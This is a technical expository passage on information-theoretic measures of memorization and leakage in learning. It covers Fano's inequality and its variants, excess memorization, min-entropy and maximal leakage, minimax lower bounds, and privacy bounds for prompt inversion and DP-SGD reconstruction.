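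If V is the answer key, H(V|P) is zero. A decoder that recovers all ten answers then gives no positive lower bound on I(V;M|P), because P already determines them. The same is true of the point functions in the earlier example, where P determines which of a million items is positive. If V is the serial number, H(V|P) is 10 bits, and a decoder with a 10% error rate proves that the model carries at least 8.53 bits of information about V beyond what the distribution provides.

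More generally, H(S|P) is the uncertainty about whatever is specific to the sample. According to Brown and colleagues, this includes noise and features irrelevant to the task.

### Separating the distribution from the sample

A learner that doesn't know P has to find out something about it to make good predictions. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, therefore measure excess memorization, I(S;M|P), which leaves out the information that the model carries about the distribution. They show that

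I(S;M|P) = I(S;M) − I(P;M)

The proof applies the chain rule to the information that the model carries about S and P together, in both orders:

I(S,P;M) = I(P;M) + I(S;M|P)

I(S,P;M) = I(S;M) + I(P;M|S)

The learner finds out about P only through its sample, so the variables form the chain P → S → M. Someone who has seen the sample learns nothing more about P from the model, so I(P;M|S) is zero. Setting the two lines equal gives the result.

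Four possible models of the publisher's quiz show how the two parts can vary:

| What the model stores | I(S;M) (bits) | I(P;M) (bits) | Excess memorization (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answers | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| The serial number | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| The answers and the serial number | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Whether each answer matches the corresponding bit of the serial number | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The first two models carry the same amount of information about the training data, but only the first can answer the quiz. All of the first model's information is about the distribution, so it has no excess memorization. With a million answers, I(S;M) would be a million bits, and the model would still have no excess memorization.

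The fourth model works like the two fair bits in the earlier example. It looks like random noise on its own, but an observer who knows P can recover the serial number from it exactly. Excess memorization therefore includes information that only the informed observer could extract.

Brown and colleagues make a related point about earlier results on how many bits it takes to write down an accurate predictor. Those results imply that I(S;M) must be large, but they don't show that a learner has to memorize anything specific to its sample, because a learner with enough data can often work out a predictor that depends only on P.

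To prove that excess memorization is large, Brown and colleagues first find a lower bound on the total and then subtract the most that could be about the distribution. By the data processing inequality, the model can't carry more information about P than the sample does, so

I(S;M|P) ≥ I(S;M) − I(S;P)

One copy of the publisher's key carries 10 bits about P. For the model that stores both the answers and the serial number, the formula gives 20 − 10 = 10 bits, which is exact. For the model that stores only the serial number, it gives zero, but the true value is 10 bits. The formula is too low here because it subtracts all 10 bits that the sample reveals about P, even though this model kept none of them. The method works well when the sample reveals much less about the distribution than the model carries about the sample.

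The learner must also start without knowing the distribution P. Brown and colleagues point out that a learner that knew P could ignore its data and write down the best possible predictor, with no excess memorization. The subtraction formula fails for such a learner. Suppose the publisher's copy shows only the first three answers, but the learner gets the full key elsewhere and stores it. Then I(S;M) is 3 bits and I(P;M) is 10, so the formula gives −7 when the excess memorization is zero. The missing 7 bits are I(P;M|S), which is no longer zero because the model also contains information about P that didn't come from S. The same can happen when a learner starts from a model already trained on other data from the same distribution. Counting those data as part of S makes the formula correct again.

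As with the point functions, the result depends on what counts as part of the distribution. If a customer's PIN appears in every dataset the distribution can produce, the PIN is part of P. A model could then reveal it to anyone who asked and still have zero excess memorization.

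## How much can be proved when the decoder is only partly right?

Suppose V is a string of 1,000 independent fair bits, and a decoder gets each bit wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. It recovers 900 bits on average, but the chance that it recovers all 1,000 is 0.9^1000, or about 2 × 10^−46. Applied to the whole string, Fano's inequality treats a guess with one wrong bit as a complete failure, so it guarantees only about 10^−43 bits of information. Applying the inequality to each bit separately and adding the results guarantees 531 bits.

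### Decoding one bit at a time

Call the bits V₁, …, Vₙ, and let pᵢ be the probability that the decoder guesses Vᵢ wrongly. For independent fair bits,

I(V;M) ≥ Σ (1 − h(pᵢ))

The proof starts from I(V;M) = H(V) − H(V|M). The bits are fair and independent, so H(V) = n. The chain rule splits the other term into a sum:

H(V|M) = H(V₁|M) + H(V₂|M,V₁) + … + H(Vₙ|M,V₁,…,Vₙ₋₁)

Knowing the earlier bits can't raise the average uncertainty about Vᵢ, so each term is at most H(Vᵢ|M). Fano's inequality for a single bit bounds this above by h(pᵢ), and subtracting the sum of these bounds from n gives the result.

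Only the first step, H(V) = n, uses independence. If the bits depend on one another, the correct bound is H(V) − Σ h(pᵢ). For example, if a single coin flip determined all 1,000 bits, the string would have one bit of entropy, and using n in place of H(V) would wrongly give a bound of 531 bits.

The decoder's mistakes can be correlated. Suppose training stores the string intact 90% of the time and inverts every bit the other 10%. Each bit is wrong 10% of the time, so the bit-by-bit bound is still 531 bits. But someone who has the model is uncertain only about whether training inverted the string, so the model carries 999.5 bits. The whole-string bound is better, at 899.5 bits, because the decoder gets everything right 90% of the time. That bound works best when the mistakes are concentrated in a few guesses at the string. When many guesses each contain a few wrong bits, the bit-by-bit bound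 works better.

A proof needs only the average error rate, because h is concave and Σ h(pᵢ) is therefore at most n times h of the average. In the quiz example, a learner that gets a random question wrong at most 1% of the time carries at least 100 × (1 − h(0.01)) = 91.9 bits about a key with 100 answers, whereas the lower bound from decoding the whole key at once was zero. The error rate can also be an average over all possible strings, as *Exponential Lower Bound for 2-Query Locally Decodable Codes via a Quantum Argument* points out, so the decoder may do badly on some of them.

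In *Dense Quantum Coding and a Lower Bound for 1-way Quantum Automata*, Ambainis, Nayak and colleagues use the bit-by-bit bound to find how much storage a string needs if a reader must be able to recover any one of its bits with a given error rate. They also show that the bound is nearly the best possible. For a 10% error rate, their method picks a limited set of strings such that every possible string differs from at least one of them in no more than about 10% of its positions. It stores only which of these is closest, after a random shuffle that makes every position equally likely to be wrong. For a 1,000-bit string, their formula gives about 601 bits of storage, compared with the lower bound of 531.

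The same proof works for symbols with more than two values, with the full Fano term in place of h(pᵢ). *Cryptography in a Quantum World* (2008) covers this case, including symbols with different error rates. Suppose a decoder gets each digit of a random four-digit PIN wrong 10% of the time, independently. It then gets the whole PIN wrong 34% of the time, and applying Fano's inequality to the whole PIN gives a lower bound of 7.8 bits. Applying it to each digit and adding the results gives a higher bound of 4 × (3.32 − 0.47 − 0.32), or about 10.1 bits.

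The Vᵢ can be any independent bits, including ones that record whether particular examples were in the training data. If the training data contain only a noisy copy of V, a strong data processing inequality can turn the result into a larger lower bound on I(S;M).

### Counting near misses as successes

Another approach keeps the string whole but accepts guesses that are close enough. Duchi and Wainwright (2013), in *Distance-based and continuum Fano inequalities with applications to statistical estimation*, let the user choose a distance t and count a guess as wrong only if it is further than t from the true value. Let p now be the probability of that larger error, and let N be the number of values within distance t of a guess. If N is the same for every guess,

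H(V|M) ≤ h(p) + p · log(k − N) + (1 − p) · log N

The proof is the same as for Fano's inequality, except that E records whether the guess is too far away. A successful guess now leaves N candidates, and so up to log N bits of uncertainty, instead of none. If t is zero, N is 1, so the last term vanishes and the formula becomes the usual one.

For strings of bits, the natural distance is the Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two strings differ. Take the ten-question quiz again, and suppose that the decoder gets exactly nine answers right 90% of the time and does worse the other 10%. It never gets the whole key right, so ordinary Fano guarantees only 0.0014 bits. With t = 1, the guess is a success 90% of the time. The values within distance 1 are the guess itself and the ten keys that differ from it in one answer, so N = 11. The model therefore carries at least

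10 − 0.47 − 0.1 · log 1,013 − 0.9 · log 11 = 10 − 0.47 − 1.00 − 3.11 = 5.42 bits

The bit-by-bit method gives a weaker lower bound here. If nobody knows how bad the worst 10% of guesses are, the average error per answer could be as high as 19%, so the method can prove only 3.0 bits.

A larger t makes success easier but leaves more candidates. With t = 2, N rises to 56, and even a decoder that always succeeds gives a lower bound of only 10 − log 56 = 4.2 bits. For the string of 1,000 bits, a decoder that never makes more than 100 mistakes gives a lower bound of 535 bits, slightly more than the 531 bits from its average error rate.

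Some values have fewer neighbours than others. If V is a person's age in whole years from 0 to 99, there are 11 ages within five years of 50 but only six within five years of 0. Duchi and Wainwright therefore use the largest count for successful guesses and the smallest for failures. A decoder that is always within five years then proves that there are at least log(100/11) = 3.2 bits of information about age. A decoder that always gives the right decade would prove about as much, but it could count a guess of 49 for someone aged 50 as a failure, whereas here it is a success.

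*An information diffusion Fano inequality* goes further and allows any rule for which guesses are acceptable, and any distribution of V. A slightly simplified version of its bound is

I(V;M) ≥ (1 − p) · log(1/q) − h(p)

where q is the highest probability with which any fixed guess would be acceptable. This is the same formula as the one for passwords with unequal probabilities, except that an acceptable guess no longer has to be exactly right. For example, the decoder could name five PINs and succeed if the true one is among them. A blind guesser would succeed with probability 1/2,000. If the decoder succeeds 90% of the time, the model carries at least 0.9 × 10.97 − 0.47 = 9.4 bits about the PIN.

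### When Fano's inequality is exact

For Fano's inequality to be exact, mistakes must be spread evenly over the wrong values. The best decoder's chance of error must also be the same whichever model training produces, according to Sason and Verdú (2017) in *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing*.

Karim and colleagues, in their paper on procedural hallucinations (a language model's failure to report a value that is present in its own prompt), break any shortfall in the bound into two parts. For a uniform V, the information that the guess G carries is the sum of three terms, the first of which is Fano's lower bound:

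I(V;G) = [log k − h(p) − p · log(k − 1)]
 + [h(p) − H(E|G)]
 + p · [log(k − 1) − H(V|G, guess wrong)]

The second term is positive when some guesses are more reliable than others. Fano's inequality includes h(p) bits for uncertainty about whether the guess is right, but knowing which value the decoder named may reduce that uncertainty. The third term is positive when mistakes follow a pattern. The inequality treats all k − 1 other values as equally likely after a wrong guess, even if only a few are plausible.

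As an example, suppose a hospital patient is equally likely to be in the north, south, east or west ward. The decoder always recognizes north and south patients, but says "east" for both east and west. It is wrong a quarter of the time, so Fano's inequality gives 2 − 0.81 − 0.40 = 0.79 bits. The true amount is 1.5 bits, because "north" and "south" settle the matter and "east" leaves two equally likely wards. The difference comes from both terms:

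| Part of I(V;G) | Bits |
|---|---|
| Fano's lower bound | 0.79 |
| "North" and "south" are always right, "east" only half the time | 0.31 |
| When "east" is wrong, the answer is always west | 0.40 |
| Total | 1.50 |

These terms describe only the guess. The model may carry further information that the decoder does not use, and by the chain rule the amount is I(V;M|G). If the model did distinguish east from west patients, it would carry 2 bits, and this decoder would leave half a bit unused.

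Karim and colleagues also show that no better bound is possible from p and k alone when V is uniform. For any error rate up to that of blind guessing, there is a channel that carries exactly the amount in Fano's formula. It keeps the value with probability 1 − p and otherwise replaces it with one of the others at random. A stronger bound requires knowing more about the mistakes, such as how often the decoder confuses each pair of wards.

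### Low success rates

Suppose V has 1,024 equally likely values and the decoder finds the right one 5% of the time. Blind guessing would succeed 0.098% of the time, so the model has made a correct guess 51 times as likely. Fano's inequality gives

10 − h(0.05) − 0.95 · log 1,023 = 10 − 0.29 − 9.50 = 0.21 bits

A correct guess provides 10 bits, but only one guess in 20 is correct, so the average is half a bit. Uncertainty about which guesses are correct reduces that average by more than half.

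In Karim and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-3B ranked the right word highest among about 50 candidates in 25.5% of trials when the prompt contained 256 tokens of filler. This is about 13 times the rate of blind guessing, but it proves only about 0.64 bits of information out of a possible 5.64.

A success rate of 5% is compatible with very different amounts of information. Compare two training procedures:

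- The first writes the true value into the model 5% of the time, and a randomly chosen wrong value the other 95%.
- The second always writes down a list of 20 values in random order, one of which is the true one.

The best decoder is right 5% of the time in both cases. The first model carries 0.21 bits about V, the minimum that Fano's inequality allows. The second reduces 1,024 possibilities to 20, so it carries log(1,024/20) = 5.68 bits. An attacker with one guess does equally well against either model, but an attacker with 20 guesses always succeeds against the second and succeeds only 6.8% of the time against the first.

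### Measuring the improvement in an attacker's chances

Min-entropy leakage measures the danger from a single try. It is the logarithm of the ratio between two success rates, that of the best decoder and that of the best blind guess:

log((1 − p)/q)

Here p is the best decoder's error probability and q is the probability of the most likely value. Both procedures above have a min-entropy leakage of log(0.05 × 1,024), or about 5.7 bits. Any working decoder also gives a lower bound on this leakage, and no h(p) term or assumption about wrong guesses weakens the bound.

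The measure comes from research on computer security. Braun, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, in *Quantitative notions of leakage for one-try attacks*, discuss it as an alternative to mutual information, which they consider unsuitable when the attacker has only one try. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, show why with an example from Smith, who proposed the measure. The example compares two systems, each with a random 80-bit key. One reveals the whole key if the key is divisible by 8 and otherwise reveals only that it is not. The other always reveals the first 11 bits.

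| | Reveals one key in eight | Reveals 11 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 10.2 bits | 11 bits |
| Chance of guessing the key | 12.5% | about 2 × 10^−21 |
| Min-entropy leakage | 77 bits | 11 bits |

Mutual information ranks the second system as slightly leakier, although the first reveals one key in eight. This ranking is misleading when an attacker has only one try, because mutual information measures the average number of bits revealed, not the chance of a correct guess. The problem doesn't come from Fano's inequality, which proves 9.5 of the first system's 10.2 bits of leakage from a 12.5% success rate. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) reports that, in general, ranking systems by mutual information is unrelated to ranking them by the chance of a correct guess.

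The two measures belong to one family. The Rényi entropy of order α is

H_α(V) = (1/(1 − α)) · log Σ P(v)^α

As α approaches 1, Rényi entropy becomes ordinary entropy. Higher orders give more weight to the most likely values. As α approaches infinity, only the most likely value matters, and the entropy becomes log(1/q), where q is that value's probability. This is known as min-entropy. Sason and Verdú prove a version of Fano's inequality for every positive order, using a conditional entropy due to Arimoto. For the decoder with 5% success on 1,024 values, uncertainty must fall by at least 0.21 bits at order 1, 1.79 bits at order 2 and 5.68 bits at order infinity. At order infinity the inequality becomes an equality, so the best decoder's error rate determines the remaining uncertainty exactly. *Maximal Leakage of Masked Implementations Using Mrs. Gerber's Lemma for Min-Entropy* (2023) proves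 a similar equality for a uniformly random secret key when the attacker has side information.

Sason and Verdú also show that the conditional entropy never increases with the order, so for a uniform V, mutual information is at most the min-entropy leakage. If 5% is the best possible success rate on 1,024 values, then I(V;M) must lie between 0.21 and 5.68 bits, and the two training procedures above reach the two ends of this range. If 5% is only what one decoder achieved, the lower limit still holds but the upper one doesn't.

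Min-entropy leakage can miss information when V isn't uniform. Suppose 90% of a bank's customers keep the default security code, and the model contains a note, wrong 20% of the time, of whether a customer changed it. Even when the note reads "changed", there is a 69% chance that the customer kept the default. The best guess is always the default code, so the min-entropy leakage is zero, although the note carries 0.10 bits of mutual information about the code.

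That information could still help an attacker with a different aim. Suppose the bank has ten equally large branches, and the customers who changed their codes are exactly those of one branch. An attacker guessing a customer's branch is right 10% of the time without the note and 16% with it.

Maximal leakage, the measure that Issa and colleagues propose, covers every such aim. It is the largest value of log((1 − p)/q) for any discrete secret that depends on the data, including secrets that depend on them partly by chance, as the branch does here. This looks impossible to compute, but Issa and colleagues prove that it equals

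log Σ P*(m)

where the sum runs over all possible models m, and P*(m) is the highest probability with which any possible dataset produces m. For the note, the two probabilities are both 0.8, and the maximal leakage is log 1.6 = 0.68 bits. No secret could therefore become more than 1.6 times as easy to guess, and the branch reaches this limit.

The formula depends on which datasets are possible but not on how likely they are, which is useful when the true distribution is unknown. *Sibson α-Mutual Information and Its Variational Representations* (2024) describes the approach as conservative because it always assumes the worst-case secret. When training is deterministic, maximal leakage is the logarithm of the number of different models it can produce. This may be far more than an attacker could exploit for a particular secret.

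Maximal leakage is never smaller than mutual information, and it can be many times larger. If training flips a fair bit 49% of the time, the mutual information is 0.0003 bits and the maximal leakage is 0.029 bits, about 100 times as much. Low maximal leakage is therefore a stronger guarantee than equally low mutual information. Hu and colleagues call their own Fano-type bounds nearly vacuous at the leakage levels where their system operates, and they use maximal leakage as the theoretical limit for every attacker. In the earlier example based on their system, Fano's inequality gives a lower bound of 0.06 bits on the mutual information, but the attacker succeeds five times as often as blind guessing, which corresponds to 2.3 bits of min-entropy leakage.

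Maximal leakage is still an average over models. Issa and colleagues assume the designer can tolerate an output that reveals everything if it is rare enough. If training writes a customer's PIN into the model one time in a hundred, maximal leakage and min-entropy leakage are both about 6.7 bits, while mutual information is 0.13 bits. The 6.7 bits correspond to a hundredfold rise in the average chance of guessing the PIN correctly.

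Mutual information remains the more useful measure for proving how much a learner must memorize, because it obeys the chain rule. The bit-by-bit bound uses the chain rule to add up small amounts of information about many bits, and the formula that separates excess memorization from information about the distribution also relies on it. Sason and Verdú note that Arimoto's conditional entropy doesn't obey the chain rule at any order other than 1, and that the standard proof of Fano's inequality therefore fails at those orders.

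## Where is Fano's inequality standard in statistical learning theory?

Statisticians mostly use Fano's inequality in the opposite direction from the arguments so far, which used a successful decoder to show that the model carries information. A textbook proof in statistical learning theory starts from an upper limit on the information in the data and shows that every learner makes errors.

The algebra is the same. For a uniform V with k values, the simpler form of the leakage bound is I(V;M) ≥ (1 − p) · log k − 1. Solving it for p gives

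p ≥ 1 − (I(V;M) + 1)/log k

Everything the model reveals about V comes from the training data S, so I(V;M) ≤ I(V;S), and therefore

p ≥ 1 − (I(V;S) + 1)/log k

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the learner, so the limit holds for every algorithm, however much computing power it uses. Suppose V has 1,024 equally likely values. If a decoder identifies the right one from the model half the time, the model carries at least 4 bits about V. It also follows that no algorithm can identify the right value more than half the time when the data carry at most 4 bits about V.

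When V is a single fair bit, the simpler form gives no useful bound. The full form shows that the error is at least p, where p ≤ ½ solves h(p) = 1 − I(V;S). For example, if the data carry 0.53 bits of information about V, every learner has an error of at least 10%.

### Fano's method for minimax risk

In most estimation problems the unknown is continuous, such as the average effect of a drug, and the loss grows with the size of the error. A learner's worst-case risk is its largest expected loss over all possible values of the unknown. Fano's method gives a lower bound on the minimax risk, which is the lowest worst-case risk any learner can achieve.

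In the version that Scarlett and Cevher give, the proof picks k values of the unknown, any two of them at least a distance Δ apart, and draws one at random. That choice is V. The data come from the distribution that belongs to the chosen value, and the learner produces an estimate. As in the earlier example with lists of numbers, the decoder names the candidate nearest to the estimate, so the estimate must miss by at least Δ/2 at least as often as the decoder errs. If the loss is the squared error, the learner's average loss is at least p · Δ²/4. Its worst case over all values is no better than its average over these k, so

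minimax risk ≥ (Δ²/4) · (1 − (I(V;S) + 1)/log k)

The remaining task is to find an upper limit on I(V;S). The usual tool is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily observations from a distribution P can be told apart from observations from a distribution Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x))

The divergence D is zero only if the two distributions are identical. For a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, D is 0.029 bits per toss. Divergences add up over independent observations, so 100 tosses give 2.9 bits.

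Let P_v be the distribution of the data S when V = v, and let Q be the average of all the P_v. The mutual information I(V;S) is then the average of the divergence D(P_v‖Q) over v. Q is often awkward to calculate with, but replacing it with another distribution never makes the average divergence smaller, so a more convenient distribution still gives an upper bound on I(V;S).

In the earlier example of 1,024 lists of numbers, setting the one non-zero entry to +0.235 or −0.235 puts any two lists at least 0.33 apart. The learner receives 100 noisy copies of the list, each with independent Gaussian noise of variance 1 on every entry. Q is the distribution of pure noise around a list of zeros. For Gaussian noise, the divergence is the squared distance between the two centres, divided by twice the variance and by ln 2 to convert it to bits. This gives 0.04 bits per copy, so 100 copies carry at most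 4 bits about V. The decoder must therefore be wrong at least half the time, and the minimax risk is at least 0.0276 × 0.5, or about 0.014. If the position of the non-zero entry were known in advance, averaging its 100 observations would give a risk of 0.01.

The proof can use any size for the non-zero entry, because the learner's guarantee has to cover every size. If the proof halves the size, the data carry at most 1 bit and the decoder errs at least 80% of the time, but each mistake adds a quarter as much loss, so the bound falls to 0.0055. If the proof doubles the size, the limit on the information rises to about 16 bits, which is more than the 10 bits of entropy, so the proof gives no bound. With n copies instead of 100, the best choice of size gives a minimax risk of at least about 1.4/n.

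A single reference distribution doesn't work well when the unknown is an entire curve, because the candidates are too varied for any one Q to be close to all of them. Proofs can then use a set of N reference distributions. Naming the one nearest to P_v takes at most log N bits, and the divergence from it accounts for the rest, so

I(V;S) ≤ log N + (largest divergence from P_v to its nearest reference)

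Scarlett and Cevher use this version, due to Yang and Barron, for estimating a probability density whose total rise and fall is limited. With n samples, the squared error of any estimator shrinks no faster than n^(−2/3), so eight times as much data reduces the bound only fourfold. Yang and Barron proved a matching upper bound, so the rate in the lower bound can't be improved.

Scarlett and Cevher trace the reduction to a 1977 paper by Ibragimov and Has'minskii on estimating an infinite-dimensional parameter in Gaussian white noise. Has'minskii applied it to density estimation the next year, according to the history in *Robust density estimation over star-shaped density classes* (2025). Yu's 1997 paper "Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam" covered it alongside other methods for proving lower bounds, and Yang and Barron published their version in 1999. In 2019, Scarlett and Cevher listed 20 kinds of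 problem for which researchers had used the inequality, including matrix completion and reconstructing evolutionary trees. *Characterizing the minimax rate of nonparametric regression under bounded star-shaped constraints* (2024) calls its lower-bound arguments well known and includes the details only for completeness.

### Counting samples

The same reasoning shows how much data a problem needs. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely hypotheses and each sample carries at most 0.05 bits about which one is true. A learner with a 10% error rate needs at least 8.53 bits, as in the quiz. If the samples are independent of one another once V is fixed, n samples carry at most 0.05 · n bits, so

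n ≥ 8.53/0.05 = 170.6

The learner needs at least 171 samples. The simpler form of the inequality would give a minimum of only 160. With a 50% error rate, the minimum falls to 80, and with no errors it rises to 200.

Without the independence condition, adding up the information in M and Z separately can give the wrong total. In the earlier example with two fair bits, it would have given zero instead of 1 bit.

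Having 171 samples doesn't guarantee success. Suppose each sample reveals the true hypothesis with probability 0.005 and is otherwise blank. Each sample then carries exactly 0.005 × 10 = 0.05 bits, but the learner needs 460 samples to reduce the chance of error to 10%. Many of the non-blank samples repeat what an earlier one revealed, and the calculation counts their information each time.

### Combining the two directions

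A resource lower bound combines a lower bound on the information, which follows from the decoder's success, with an upper bound set by a limited resource. The resource must be large enough that the upper bound is at least as large as the lower bound. In the example above, the resource was the number of samples. In the quiz, it was the size of the model file, which had to be at least nine bits. It can also be the length of a message, as in proofs about memorization that use one-way communication games.

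Group testing is an example where the resource is queries. A laboratory wants to find 10 infected people among 1,000 by testing pooled samples, and each test shows only whether the pool contains an infected person. If every set of 10 people is equally likely, V has 77.8 bits of entropy. A 10% error rate requires 69.6 bits of information, and a test with two outcomes provides at most one bit, so the laboratory needs at least 70 tests. If each result is wrong 10% of the time, a test provides at most 0.53 bits, and the minimum rises to 131 tests. Both minimums hold even if the laboratory chooses each pool after seeing the earlier results.

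Privacy rules can also limit how much information each answer carries. *The Price of Privacy in Untrusted Recommendation Engines* (Banerjee, Hegde and Massoulié, 2012) studies a recommender system that has to sort items into groups without seeing anyone's true ratings. Each user's device adds randomness to its answer, so no answer is more than e^ε times as likely under one set of ratings as under another. Each answer then carries at most 1.44 · ε bits. If there are k possible groupings, the number of users must be at least proportional to (log k)/ε, a result that Banerjee and colleagues call a "standard use of Fano's inequality".

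They also show that a ceiling of this kind can be much too high. Suppose each of N films belongs to one of two groups, and each user has seen one random film and answers one yes-or-no question. The groups have N bits of entropy and each answer carries at most one bit, so the simple argument gives a minimum of about N users. The number actually needed grows as N², because each user knows so little and can send only one bit. For 1,000 films, that means on the order of a million users rather than a thousand. To prove the stronger result, Banerjee and colleagues had to calculate how poorly a question chosen in advance matches what a user happens to know.

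In other cases, a crude upper bound on the information in each sample is enough. In *Learning CNF formulas from uniform random solutions in the local lemma regime*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove that the number of random solutions needed to identify a logical formula with n true-or-false variables grows at least as fast as log n, even when no two clauses share a variable. Fano's inequality gives this rate because the formula can have on the order of n · log n bits of entropy, while each solution is a string of n bits and so can provide at most n bits of information about the formula.

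### A detailed case: certifying low-rank approximations

A low-rank approximation replaces a large matrix with a simpler one that keeps only a few directions. Algorithms usually add directions until the error is small enough, so they must check the error along the way. *Information Limits of Low-Rank Approximation Certification*, from October 2026, is about how many queries this checking requires when the matrix is too large to inspect. Each query returns the product of the matrix and a vector the checker chooses.

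The checker has a target error ρ and a margin g. It must reject every approximation whose error is at least ρ and accept every one whose error is at most ρ − g, and the probability of any mistake must not exceed δ. It may face up to W sequences of approximations, in each of which every approximation extends the one before. The paper shows that the necessary number of queries is proportional to

(√log(W + 1) + log(1/δ))/g²

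for a fixed target and a small enough margin. The square root comes from Fano's inequality.

The proof needs only one approximation from each sequence, W in all. As described earlier, the proof draws the matrix according to a random label V, which here runs from 1 to W, and the decoder picks the one approximation that the checker accepts. When V = i, approximation i has an error close to ρ − 2g, and all the others have errors of about ρ + 2g or more, so a checker that makes no mistakes accepts only approximation i. If δ is at most 25% and W is at least 16, Fano's inequality requires at least ½ · log W bits of information about V.

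For the ceiling, the proof shows that each query supplies at most one new random vector whose distribution depends on V. This is true even when the checker bases its queries on earlier responses. The divergence between the vectors for two different labels is at most proportional to g² · d, where d is the number of dimensions that the proof uses to encode the label. The encoding assigns a subspace to each label, and the number of subspaces that are far enough apart grows exponentially with d². So W labels need only about √log W dimensions. After s queries, the checker has information at most proportional to s · g² · √log W. Since it needs ½ · log W, the number of queries must be at least proportional to

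log W/(g² · √log W) = √log W/g²

The paper also gives a method that achieves this rate by multiplying the matrix by random Gaussian vectors and reusing the responses for every approximation. In simulations, the number of queries grew as (log W)^0.488, close to the predicted exponent of 0.5.

The proof establishes how the required number of queries grows, but its constants are too small to predict the number itself. For a target error of 50%, a margin of 0.1 percentage points, and a permitted failure rate of 25%, the Fano argument with the paper's constants gives a lower bound of only 57 queries for a million sequences. A separate argument based on just one approximation gives a lower bound of 2,708. The result also concerns the worst case over matrices of every size. It can't hold at each fixed size, because n queries are enough to recover a matrix with n columns completely.

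### Limiting what an attacker can reconstruct

Privacy researchers apply the rearranged inequality with an attacker as the decoder. If V is uniform,

attacker's success rate ≤ (I(V;M) + 1)/log k

One working decoder is enough to prove leakage, as in *Beyond Homophily*, but limiting reconstruction requires an upper bound on I(V;M) that holds against every possible decoder. The bound must therefore come from the design of the system, such as the noise that training adds.

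*Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Schatbakhsh, 2026) applies the formula to a language model that runs its first layers on a user's device and the rest on a server. The server receives the activations (the numbers the device's layers compute) and may try to reconstruct the prompt from them. Here V is the prompt, and the activations replace M. With a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens (words or word fragments), there are 2^150 possible ten-token prompts. If the activations carried at most 29 bits about the prompt, no attack could recover all of it more than (29 + 1)/150 = 20% of the time.

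This calculation requires all prompts to be equally likely, which real prompts are not. If 30% of users send the same prompt, an attacker who sees nothing can recover 30% of prompts, but the formula gives a limit of only 0.7% for zero leakage. Replacing log k with log(1/q), where q is the probability of the most common prompt, makes the limit valid. In this example, it becomes 58%.

The ceiling on information is also hard to establish. Noorbakhsh and colleagues compress each token's activations into a small set of numbers, and the smallest set in their experiments has 256. Even if each number held only one bit, the guaranteed ceiling would be 256 bits per token, while 15 bits are enough to identify a token. The theorem therefore guarantees no protection at these settings. In experiments, the defence did reduce the recovery of sensitive tokens by 15–35%, but such results depend on the attacker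 used. When they tested an older kind of defence, the attacker used during training got only about 50% of the tokens right, but a freshly trained one recovered more than 85% from the same activations.

Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, derive an upper bound on the information that training reveals about one record. They study DP-SGD, a standard method for private training that limits each example's influence on every update and adds Gaussian noise. The bound follows from the noise level and the chance that an example takes part in each update. It doesn't depend on the network's size or architecture, so developers can calculate it before training.

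For the next step, Bourne and Allison use rate–distortion theory instead of Fano's inequality, because an attacker who reconstructs a photograph imperfectly may still do harm. Rate–distortion theory gives the smallest average error possible with a given number of bits. Suppose the secret is a person's height, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 7 cm. An attacker who knows only the distribution would guess the mean and have a typical (root-mean-square) error of 7 cm. Each bit of information can at best halve this error, so if training reveals at most one bit, every attacker's typical error is at least 3.5 cm.

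Their analysis assumes a very strong attacker that sees the network's parameters after every training step and knows all the other training records and the distribution from which the records come. On four image datasets, including CelebA's photographs of celebrities, the method still guaranteed some reconstruction error at privacy settings that practitioners consider weak. The attacks in their experiments had larger errors than the guaranteed minimum, partly because the bound is loose.

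The guarantee assumes that each record has finite precision and is an independent draw from the same distribution. If the same photograph appears twice in the training data, an attacker who knows every other record already has a copy, even if training reveals little. Preparing the data with statistics from the whole training set, such as its average brightness, also breaks the independence assumption. The guarantee is an average over records, so an attacker may reconstruct a few much more accurately than the limit suggests.

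## Must an accurate model keep whole training examples?

For at least one kind of prediction problem, an accurate model must keep almost all the information in about a third of its training examples, including random errors that don't help it predict anything. Brown and colleagues prove this for a simplified version of language modelling in which the model predicts the next bit of a string.

An earlier paper, *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019), deals only with labels. It counts a label as memorized if the model usually gets it right when the example is in the training data and usually gets it wrong when the example is left out. Feldman proved that learners sometimes have to memorize labels to reach the best possible accuracy. But a label from ten classes has at most 3.3 bits of entropy, while the strings in the next-bit task can have hundreds or thousands of bits.

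### The prediction task

The data come from N subpopulations, each with its own reference string of d random bits. Each example comes from one subpopulation and contains that subpopulation's identifier and a prefix of its reference string. The label is the next bit in the string. The prefix length is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to d − 1.

With probability δ, a fresh coin flip replaces a copied bit. The flip matches the original bit half the time, so each copied bit is wrong with probability δ/2. The same applies to the label.

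Suppose a subpopulation's reference string is 01101001. One training example might be the prefix 0110 with the label 1. At test time the model might get the prefix 01 from the same subpopulation, and the right answer would be 1, the third bit. The training example contains that bit, so a model that kept the example can answer correctly.

The problem instance P consists of the reference strings and the frequencies of the subpopulations. The learner is given the distribution from which P is drawn, but not P itself. It receives n examples and produces a model M, whose error rate is guaranteed to be at most ε above that of the best possible learner from n examples.

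### Examples that are alone in their subpopulation

A singleton is a training example that is the only one from its subpopulation. In the simplest case there are as many subpopulations as examples, all equally common. A given example is then a singleton if the other n − 1 examples all come from elsewhere, which has probability

(1 − 1/n)^(n−1) ≈ 1/e ≈ 37%

With 1,000 examples from 1,000 subpopulations, about 368 subpopulations are singletons, meaning they have exactly one training example. Each subpopulation supplies one test in 1,000, so about 37% of tests come from singletons. On these tests, the learner has only one training string from the same subpopulation.

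The focus on singletons comes from Feldman, who argues they are common in real data because images and text contain many rare subpopulations. For example, if the frequency of the i-th most common of 50,000 subpopulations is proportional to 1/i, about 17% of 50,000 examples are singletons. With ten classes, a learner that doesn't fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible.

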